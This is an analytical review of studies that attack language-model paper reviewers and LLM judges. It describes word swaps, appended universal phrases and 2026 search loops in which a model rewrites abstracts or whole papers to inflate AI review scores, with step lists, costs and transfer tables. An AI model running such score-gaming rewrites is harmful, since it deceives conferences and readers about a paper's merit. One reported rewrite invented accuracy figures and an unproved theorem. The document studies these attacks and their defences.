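Here φ(x) is the density at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the other draws are lower, and it is multiplied by n because any of the n draws could be the highest. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 50 draws as 4.498 standard deviations. The distribution is symmetric, so the highest draw is on average half that distance above the mean, or about 2.25 standard deviations. An approximation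 by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives almost the same answer.

In the example, the highest of the 50 totals would average 56 + 2.25 × 2 = 60.5, so the attacker would appear to have gained 4.5 points without changing the text. The highest total would also exceed a single earlier score by at least one point about 94% of the time, and each of those cases would be a success under Lin and colleagues' rule.

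The real attacks choose among fewer than 50 versions, because they use some queries only to rank words. But the gain from luck shrinks slowly as the number of draws falls. A table from the University of Washington lists the expected highest value as 1.97 standard deviations above the mean for 25 draws, about the number StyleAdv used, and 1.54 for ten.

Lin and colleagues report that the gains were statistically significant in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each paper's scores before and after the attack. This rules out that scores were higher only because of which papers they happened to test. The test doesn't correct for choosing the highest score on each paper, so submitting unchanged papers 50 times and keeping the best result would also produce a significant result.

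The fall in negative comments isn't independent evidence either. The model writes the review and the scores in one response, so an attacker who picks the response with the highest scores will also tend to pick one with fewer negative comments.

The results also follow the pattern that chance would produce. GPT-4o-mini's average gain was between 3.4 and 3.8 points whether the attack changed under 1% of the characters in the edited sentences or rewrote them completely. The model could be equally sensitive to all these edits, but that would be a coincidence. Differences between models could partly reflect how much each model's scores vary. Lin and colleagues instead suggest that the GPT models' emphasis on coherence makes them more vulnerable.

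To help separate the two explanations, Lin and colleagues could have scored each unaltered paper as many times as the attack scores altered versions and kept the highest total, but they report no such control. Any extra gain in the altered papers would estimate what the edits contributed, while equal gains would provide no evidence that the edits helped.

Scoring the final altered paper several more times would show whether the edits raise its average score, which is the more practical question. An author can pick the best of 50 scores at home, but the conference will run its own review, so only a higher average helps. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), a later study of rewritten papers, uses three reviews per paper to compare score gains with ordinary variation.

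### How much AI review scores vary

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, measured this variation under fairly similar conditions. They also used GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.3 and had it score 11,513 ICLR submissions three times each. The three scores for a paper had an average standard deviation of 0.227 on a scale from 1 to 10. Because the model gave most papers nearly the same score, even this small deviation meant that only about 42% of the variation in scores reflected consistent differences between papers.

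Lin and colleagues added up eight scores, and the total varies more than any one of them. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.227, the standard deviation of the total is:

0.227 × √(8 + 56ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the random variation in two scores. The total has a standard deviation of 0.64 if the scores vary independently (ρ = 0) and 1.82 if they all rise and fall together (ρ = 1). The highest of 50 totals would be 1.4 to 4.1 points above the mean, compared with the 3.4 to 3.8 points that GPT-4o-mini's totals gained under attack.

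The scores probably move together to some extent, because the model bases all eight on the same review. Luck could therefore explain much of the gain, perhaps all of it. This estimate is rough, because Huang and Zhou's model read just the title and abstract and gave one score, while Lin and colleagues' models read the paper's sections. Whole-number scores also don't follow a normal distribution closely.

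Newer models also rate the same paper differently from one review to the next. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review the same ten papers ten times each, again with an overall rating from 1 to 10. The standard deviation of that rating was 0.48 for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the other four models in between. With that much variation, the highest single rating from 50 reviews would exceed the average by about 1.1 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.8 points for Gemini.

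The variation may be concentrated in certain papers. In *Review Arcade* (2026), four open models reviewed papers three times at a temperature of 1.0. The score was the same every time for 59.5% of the papers and differed by more than half a point for 22.1%. An attacker who happened to choose a paper with a stable score would gain little from repeated tries.

*APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI reviewers agree with themselves on a second run more than human committees agree with each other. But AI reviewers can be more consistent than people and still vary enough for the best of 50 scores to be misleading.

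Scores can also change when a company updates its model. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus on 183 ICLR submissions. The share on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with the later version. The drop was 53 points between two versions of Gemini on 60 submissions. Lin and colleagues attacked each model directly and did not test transfer, so their results provide little evidence about whether an edit chosen for one version would work on the next.

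### "Explicit" and "paragon"

Lin and colleagues illustrate the attacks with a sentence about a model that researchers could use for "implicit relation discovery". BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to its opposite, "explicit". TextFooler changed "The model" to "The paragon". A paragon is a model in the sense of a perfect example, so this is another synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

They describe the word-level attacks as preserving meaning and support this with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using BERT's embeddings. The edited sentences scored 0.98 for BERT-Attack and 0.99 for TextFooler, where identical sentences score 1. These scores are averages over sentences in which most words stayed the same, and one wrong word can make a correct description of a method false, so they can't show that the technical claims survived.

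A change in meaning has different consequences in AI review than in sentiment analysis. If an edit makes a paper claim better results than it has, a higher score may be a reasonable response to false information. Replacing "model" with "paragon" only makes the sentence confusing, so the score should stay the same or fall. If the score reliably rose after such an edit, the reviewer would be making a mistake, even though the edit changed the meaning. It would also be a mistake for the score to reliably rise after most misspellings.

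### Earlier attacks on essay graders

Researchers had already tested automated essay scoring with changes that should lower an essay's score. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) describes tests with shuffled sentences and with well-written essays on the wrong topic. Two scoring models handled these essays badly, and the paper proposes checking coherence and relevance separately.

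*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) tested scoring models on essays altered in several ways, including by adding and deleting text. One model gave higher scores to about half of the essays with added text than to the originals, and those scores rose by about 30% on average. Another model raised the score for only 8.6% of the essays with added text. The altered essays don't have to keep their original meaning in such a test, because it is known in advance whether the score should rise or fall.

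*AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) says these errors occur because scoring models treat an essay as a collection of words and largely ignore how the words fit together. The score can barely move when a change ruins the argument, yet shift sharply after a minor change of wording. Jia and Liang distinguished these two weaknesses in 2017.

### Attacks on language models as judges

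Companies and researchers also use language models to judge other models' answers. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text when added at the end. Their search tries each word in a vocabulary, keeps the one that most raises the average score over a set of training texts, and then chooses the next word in the same way.

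They ran the search on FlanT5-xl, a small open model, using 40 summaries of news articles and 24 replies from conversations. They then tested the phrases on other articles and conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, adding four words raised the average overall score from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for replies.

This result doesn't have the best-of-many problem, because Raina and colleagues chose the phrases on one set of texts and measured their effect on another. They also reduced the noise by calculating each score from FlanT5-xl's probabilities:

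score = Σₖ k · P(k)

Here P(k) is the probability that the model gives the score k. If the model gives a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, the score is 3.4 every time. With only the final scores, Lin and colleagues couldn't have used this method, but they could have averaged repeated reviews.

The phrases worked much less well when the judge chose the better of two texts. The average probability that it preferred the altered text rose from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparisons are harder to attack because the phrase has to work against whatever text the altered one is compared with. However, comparing every pair among 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 queries, while scoring each summary separately takes 16.

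The phrases transferred to Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 with mixed success. They worked well on most of these models for scores of how well a reply continued a conversation, but less well on the more powerful models for scores of overall quality.

Raina and colleagues tried to detect the phrases by flagging texts with high perplexity. The best F1 scores ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. The lowest of these was barely better than the 0.67 that flagging every text would score, since half of the test texts had an added phrase. Lin and colleagues propose the same kind of detector for peer review as future work. It would have to avoid flagging papers for their equations and unusual technical terms, to which a language model can also assign low probability.

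Raina and colleagues reject defences that paraphrase or randomly alter the text before judging it. Small changes in wording need not matter when classifying sentiment, but a judge may be scoring fluency or style, which the defence would alter. The same objection applies to an AI reviewer that scores clarity.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports a broader test of judge models, with 15 attacks and eight defences. No family of models resisted all the attacks.

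## 2026: raising AI review scores by rewriting the paper

The word swaps that Lin and colleagues tried on AI reviewers in 2025 left phrases like "The paragon" in otherwise normal papers. In 2026, several teams had a language model rewrite whole passages instead. The new text is fluent and visible, and it doesn't break conference rules against hidden instructions because it contains none. The attack is also hard to distinguish from ordinary revision, since many authors already polish their writing with language models.

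A rewritten passage may share few words with the original, so a limit on the number of changed words no longer makes sense. The new limit is that human experts should judge the rewritten paper to have the same merit as the original.

### Merit as the constraint

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, give this idea a mathematical form. Let f(x) be the AI reviewer's score for a manuscript x, and V(x) the score that a consensus of responsible human experts would give it. The attacker looks for

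x* = the x′ with the largest f(x′), where |V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε and PPL(x′) ≤ λ

PPL is perplexity, and the limit λ on it keeps the text fluent. The tolerance ε allows for noise in human reviewing. Jin and colleagues' definition for TextFooler used ε for the minimum similarity between two texts, but here the two versions can say different things as long as experts rate them about equally.

Suppose experts would give both versions of a paper a 5, but the AI reviewer gives the original a 3 and the rewrite a 5. The attack has succeeded even though the rewrite got the right score, because success is defined by inconsistency between the scores. If two papers of equal merit get very different scores, at least one of the scores is wrong.

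The constraint also means that a rewrite doesn't count as an attack if it makes the paper so much clearer that experts would raise their own scores by more than ε.

Nobody can compute V, so every study needs a substitute for it. Li and colleagues edit only the abstract and assume this doesn't change the paper's merit.

### Rewriting the abstract

Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, also edits only the abstract. The attack is a search guided by review scores:

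1. A language model writes eight paraphrases of the abstract.
2. The attacker discards any whose BERTScore similarity to the original is below 0.85, or whose perplexity is more than 1.2 times the original's.
3. The attacker puts each remaining paraphrase into the paper, gets eight reviews of the result and averages the scores.
4. The language model sees these paraphrases with their scores and writes eight more, aiming higher.
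5. After 32 rounds, the attacker keeps the version with the highest average.

Rewriting a paper this way takes 2,048 reviews. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 acted as reviewers, following each conference's guidelines. Kaneko collected 128 preprints from 2025 for each of five conferences. The conferences had not accepted these papers, and the AI reviewers had given each one less than half the maximum score. The table covers four of the conferences. The last column gives the range across five models that wrote the paraphrases.

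| Conference guidelines | Scale | Original | Paraphrased without scores as a guide | After the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9–4.8 |
| ICML | 1–5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0–3.7 |
| ICLR | 0–10 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2–6.4 |
| AAAI | 1–8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4–5.7 |

Picking the highest-scoring of about 250 versions favours those that scored well by chance, a problem Lin and colleagues' search also had. Averaging eight reviews removes much of this effect. Kaneko's tests on other reviewers, described below, are better evidence because the model that scores the final version played no part in choosing it.

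Li and colleagues used a shorter search of five rounds, each with four new abstracts and six reviews per abstract. The search took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. They attacked GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and each model wrote the abstracts used to attack it. The main results cover 80 rejected papers, half of them human-written submissions to ICLR 2025 and half AI-generated submissions to Agents4Science, a conference for research written by AI.

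The study tested three ways of rewriting. The first preserves the meaning exactly, and the model checks its own paraphrases for equivalence. The second, which worked best, writes a new abstract from a summary of the paper. The third exaggerates the paper's contribution.

To measure success, they collected eight reviews of the original paper and eight of the final version. An attack had to raise the average rating and pass a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether chance could easily explain the difference. The test ranks all 16 ratings from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks of the eight from the final version. It then calculates how often randomly splitting the ratings into two groups of eight would give a total at least that high. The attack passes if this would happen less than 5% of the time.

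In an example from the paper, the original gets ratings of 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the new version gets 5, 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5 and 5. There are 12,870 ways to divide these ratings into two groups of eight, and only eight of them favour the new version this strongly. The probability of such a split arising by chance is about 0.0006, so the attack passes easily.

When Li and colleagues counted the best of the three methods for each paper, the average rating rose for more than 60% of papers. This is weak evidence, because if rewriting had no effect, the original average and the three new ones would be draws from the same distribution, and one of the new ones would be the highest up to 75% of the time. When a rise had to pass the significance test to count, the success rate was about 38%. At least some of the effect is real, because each method has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so chance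 alone would produce a success rate of at most 15%.

Among the papers that passed the test, the average gains on a 10-point scale were 1.31 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 for GPT 5.4 Mini. If the other papers gained nothing, the averages over all the papers would be roughly 0.5 and 0.3.

The attack worked best on papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected. More than half of those with an initial rating below 4 passed the test, compared with under 30% of borderline papers. The attack did less well on 20 medical papers from *Nature Communications*, where the abstract makes up about 1.5% of the text instead of 3.5%. It succeeded on four of them against Gemini 3 Flash and on one against GPT 5.4 Mini, when chance alone would produce one success in 20.

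### Rewriting the whole paper

Baumann and colleagues rewrote entire papers without any search. They gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of it, and asked for an improved version that would score higher. They call this "paper laundering", and it costs about $0.25 per paper.

They tested 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 under 24 conditions, which combined four versions of the prompt, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly all conditions. GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than GPT-5.1's with every reviewer. Each condition used a single rewrite rather than the best of several, so luck should lower scores as often as it raises them. The gain is smaller than in the other studies but less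 likely to be due to luck.

The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang and colleagues combined whole-paper editing with a search. They divided each paper into three zones. The attacker may rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, but may not add scientific claims that the original doesn't support. The attacker may also reword descriptions of methods and results without changing the facts. The attacker must leave data, tables, figures, equations and proofs as they are.

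In each round, one language model lists the complaints that recur in three AI reviews of the paper. Another chooses from about 20 editing strategies and revises the paper, which then gets three new reviews. The attacker keeps the revision only if the reviews improve in both score and tone, and stops after at most eight rounds.

They tested this on more than 500 preprints with middling scores. They counted an attack as successful if the average rating rose by at least one point out of 10.

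| Reviewer | Before | After | Gain | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |

Averaged over the three models, scores rose by 1.21 points and the success rate was 75.1%. Random variation between reviews explains little of this, because repeated reviews of the same paper had an average standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28. But the gains leveled off, and papers with real gaps in their experiments, such as tests on a single dataset, tended to stall at 5.0 to 5.5, just below the acceptance threshold.

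Yang and colleagues also compared four methods on a smaller set of papers. With Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, a single rewrite like Baumann and colleagues' raised scores by 0.33 points, a shortened version of Kaneko's attack raised them by 0.46, and the full attack raised them by 1.53. An AI agent that revised the paper for eight rounds without trying to exploit the reviewer raised them by 0.90, so an author could get more than half of the full attack's gain by repeatedly revising with an AI assistant.

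### Praise is easier to gain than criticism is to remove

Yang and colleagues had a language model compare the reviews before and after each round of editing. The reviewer's praise grew stronger in 86.1% of rounds. Its criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in the other 31.6%. In 18.4% of rounds, the praise and the criticism both grew stronger. Even among the rounds that raised the overall score, the criticism became harsher in 15.8%.

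They conclude that AI reviewers are easier to impress than to convince. Making the list of contributions more prominent gives the reviewer something to praise, but explaining why an experiment is missing may draw attention to the gap.

Part of the difference may come from the search itself. The attacker accepted a revision only if the praise had clearly improved, but tolerated slightly harsher criticism. Each later round built on an accepted revision, but the judge still compared the new revision's reviews with those of the original paper. Later rounds therefore started from a version that had already received better praise than the original, but not necessarily milder criticism.

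The attacker most often kept revisions that changed how the paper presented its place in the field. It kept 49.3% of those that rewrote the related-work section to stress what was new and 44.9% of those that expanded the discussion of existing results, compared with 27.8% of those that included local polishing and 30.8% of all revisions. Most revisions combined several edits, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any single edit.

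One paper's score rose from 3 (reject) to 6 (just above the acceptance threshold). The paper tested a new measure on two datasets, which the original review called too few for a leading conference. The attacker rewrote the paper to describe the two datasets as "complementary data regimes". The new review repeated that phrase when listing the paper's strengths, though it still mentioned the narrow scope of the experiments.

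### Transfer to other reviewers

An author usually doesn't know which model a conference or reviewer will use, so a rewrite has to work on models it wasn't designed for. Kaneko's rewrites partly did. Across the five conferences, the original papers averaged 2.7. After an attack, they averaged 4.2 to 4.5 with the AI reviewer that had guided the search and 3.2 to 3.8 with others. The gain was smaller with other reviewers because some of the original gain came from lucky scores and wording that suited only the first model.

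Yang and colleagues' results vary more. The table shows average gains in points.

| Search guided by | Reviewed by Sonnet 4 | Reviewed by Sonnet 4.5 | Reviewed by GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

Papers rewritten to raise their scores from Sonnet 4.5 gained more when Sonnet 4 reviewed them, so the gain may depend more on how easily the reviewing model's scores can be raised than on whether the attacker guessed which model it would be. All nine gains are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests a test on as few as five papers with three reviews each. With a sample that small, the true gain behind a figure like 0.13 could easily be zero.

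The rewrites also worked under different review instructions. Yang and colleagues used ICLR's guidelines during the search, then had Sonnet 4.5 review the papers under NeurIPS's and ICML's guidelines. Scores rose by 1.20 points under ICLR's guidelines, 0.60 under NeurIPS's and 0.53 under ICML's. NeurIPS and ICML use a shorter scale, from 1 to 6. As a share of each scale's range, the gains were similar, at 13%, 12% and 11%.

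Li and colleagues tested their abstracts on the larger models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, across the two companies' models, and with two other review prompts. Success rates generally fell. When an attack succeeded, the size of the gain depended mostly on the reviewing model, and gains were again larger with Gemini models than with GPT models.

Keeping the reviewing model secret would therefore weaken these attacks without stopping them. Kaneko tested another defence, paraphrasing the abstract again before the review, and it removed part of the gain. Paraphrasing up to ten other paragraphs, as a defender who didn't know which text had been rewritten might do, helped less.

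### How well each study kept the content fixed

All four studies tried to raise the score without improving the science, but they differed in how strictly they controlled the content and how they checked it.

| Study | Limits on the rewriting | Check on the content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaneko | Abstract only, with a minimum similarity | Three PhD students compared 64 abstracts with their originals |
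| Li and colleagues | Abstract only | The rewriting model checked one of the three methods |
| Baumann and colleagues | Whole paper, keeping figures and tables | The researchers read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point |
| Yang and colleagues | Whole paper, except for the evidence | Three people compared 30 pairs of papers |

Kaneko's check is the most reassuring. The students rated how well the abstracts kept their meaning on a scale from 0 to 2, and their averages were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8. Paraphrases written without any attempt to raise the review score did about as well. Most word-substitution attacks did much worse when people judged them.

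Li and colleagues' strongest results combine three methods with different standards. They say their overclaiming method may misrepresent a paper. An AI reviewer that believes an exaggerated abstract has still made a mistake, because the rest of the paper shows what the authors did. But it has failed to check the paper's claims, which is different from being swayed by its style.

Baumann and colleagues had the least control over the rewriting. Their prompts told the model to address every weakness in the review and add missing comparisons or details, although it had no new experiments to draw on. Most changes in the five papers they read were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures, and another a new theorem with no proof in the original. A reviewer can reasonably give a higher score for additional experiments, and a human reviewer might not notice that they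 were invented either. The 0.45-point gain therefore combines the effects of style and fabrication, and five papers are too few to separate them.

Yang and colleagues set the clearest rules for editing whole papers, but their human check gave mixed results. Judges who didn't know which version was the original rated five aspects of each pair from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same). A pair passed if its total score averaged at least 8 out of 10, and only 20 of the 30 pairs did. The experimental setup scored 1.93 and the method 1.87, but the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97, so they were typically "partially different".

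Yang and colleagues see this as consistent with unchanged scientific content, since the differences are mostly in the framing. But reviewers are also supposed to assess a paper's main claims. In the paper whose score rose from 3 to 6, the attacker also added a discussion of computational complexity and a formal proposition, with a proof, that restated a known bound. The earlier review had listed the lack of a complexity analysis as a weakness, so it may have been fair to drop that criticism after the rewrite.

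### Whether clearer writing deserves a higher score

Conferences ask reviewers to rate how clearly a paper is written, so a higher score could be the right response if rewriting makes the paper easier to understand.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that clarity isn't the whole explanation. Their AI reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution rose more than their scores for presentation. The abstracts written from summaries were also slightly less predictable to GPT-2 XL, an older language model, than the originals, so they were not simply smoother. Neither result is conclusive, because someone who understands a paper better may reasonably rate its methods higher, and predictable prose isn't always clear.

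Yang and colleagues point to the two datasets that the rewrite called "complementary data regimes". The better description could justify a higher score for presentation, but it didn't broaden the evidence. They suggest having AI reviewers score the science first, from the methods and results alone, and judge the writing separately. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable, but they object to rewriting that no person checks and to a system that pushes all authors towards the style one kind of reviewer prefers.

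The most direct way to estimate V(x′) − V(x) would be to give human experts either the original or the rewritten paper and compare their scores. The human judges in Kaneko's and Yang and colleagues' studies compared the content of the two versions, not their quality. Kaneko also compared AI scores with the real ICLR scores. The AI reviewers scored the original papers 0.4 points below the human reviewers on average, and the attack raised the AI scores to as much as 1.9 points above the human scores. But the human reviewers had read the original abstracts, so we can't tell from this comparison how they would have scored the rewritten ones.

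### Newer models and smaller effects

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 papers, and the five reviewers included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. None of these studies tested the stronger models released by late 2026.

The design also separates the effect of a particular style from the effect of rewriting itself. Each rewrite changed one feature of the paper in one of two opposite directions. For example, one version might state the paper's novelty more boldly and another more cautiously. If both versions score higher than the original, the direction of the change can't explain the increase.

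| Feature | Change in score, "positive" version | Change in score, "negative" version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasis on favourable results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Boldness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

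The first three features affected scores in a clear direction, and cautious writing usually lowered scores more than bold writing raised them. Complicated prose made almost no difference. All these effects are small compared with that of asking for a stricter review in the prompt, which lowered scores by 1.36 points on average.

The reviewer models also scored the rewrites differently. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 raised its scores for the positive versions by an average of 0.09 or 0.17 points, depending on which model had rewritten the paper, and barely changed them for the negative versions. Sonnet 5 lowered its scores for the negative versions by about 0.3 points. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that rhetoric does not always raise AI scores and sometimes lowers them.

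Better reviewers can't fully explain the smaller effects, because this study and Yang and colleagues' both used GPT-5 mini as a reviewer, and the scores it gave rose less here too. The rewriting was also milder, since each version changed one feature and nobody searched for the version that scored best.

When models made all six positive changes at once, review scores rose substantially for Opus 4.8's rewrites but hardly at all for GPT-5.5's. Showing the model an AI review before its second rewrite did not consistently help more than asking it to rewrite the paper again.
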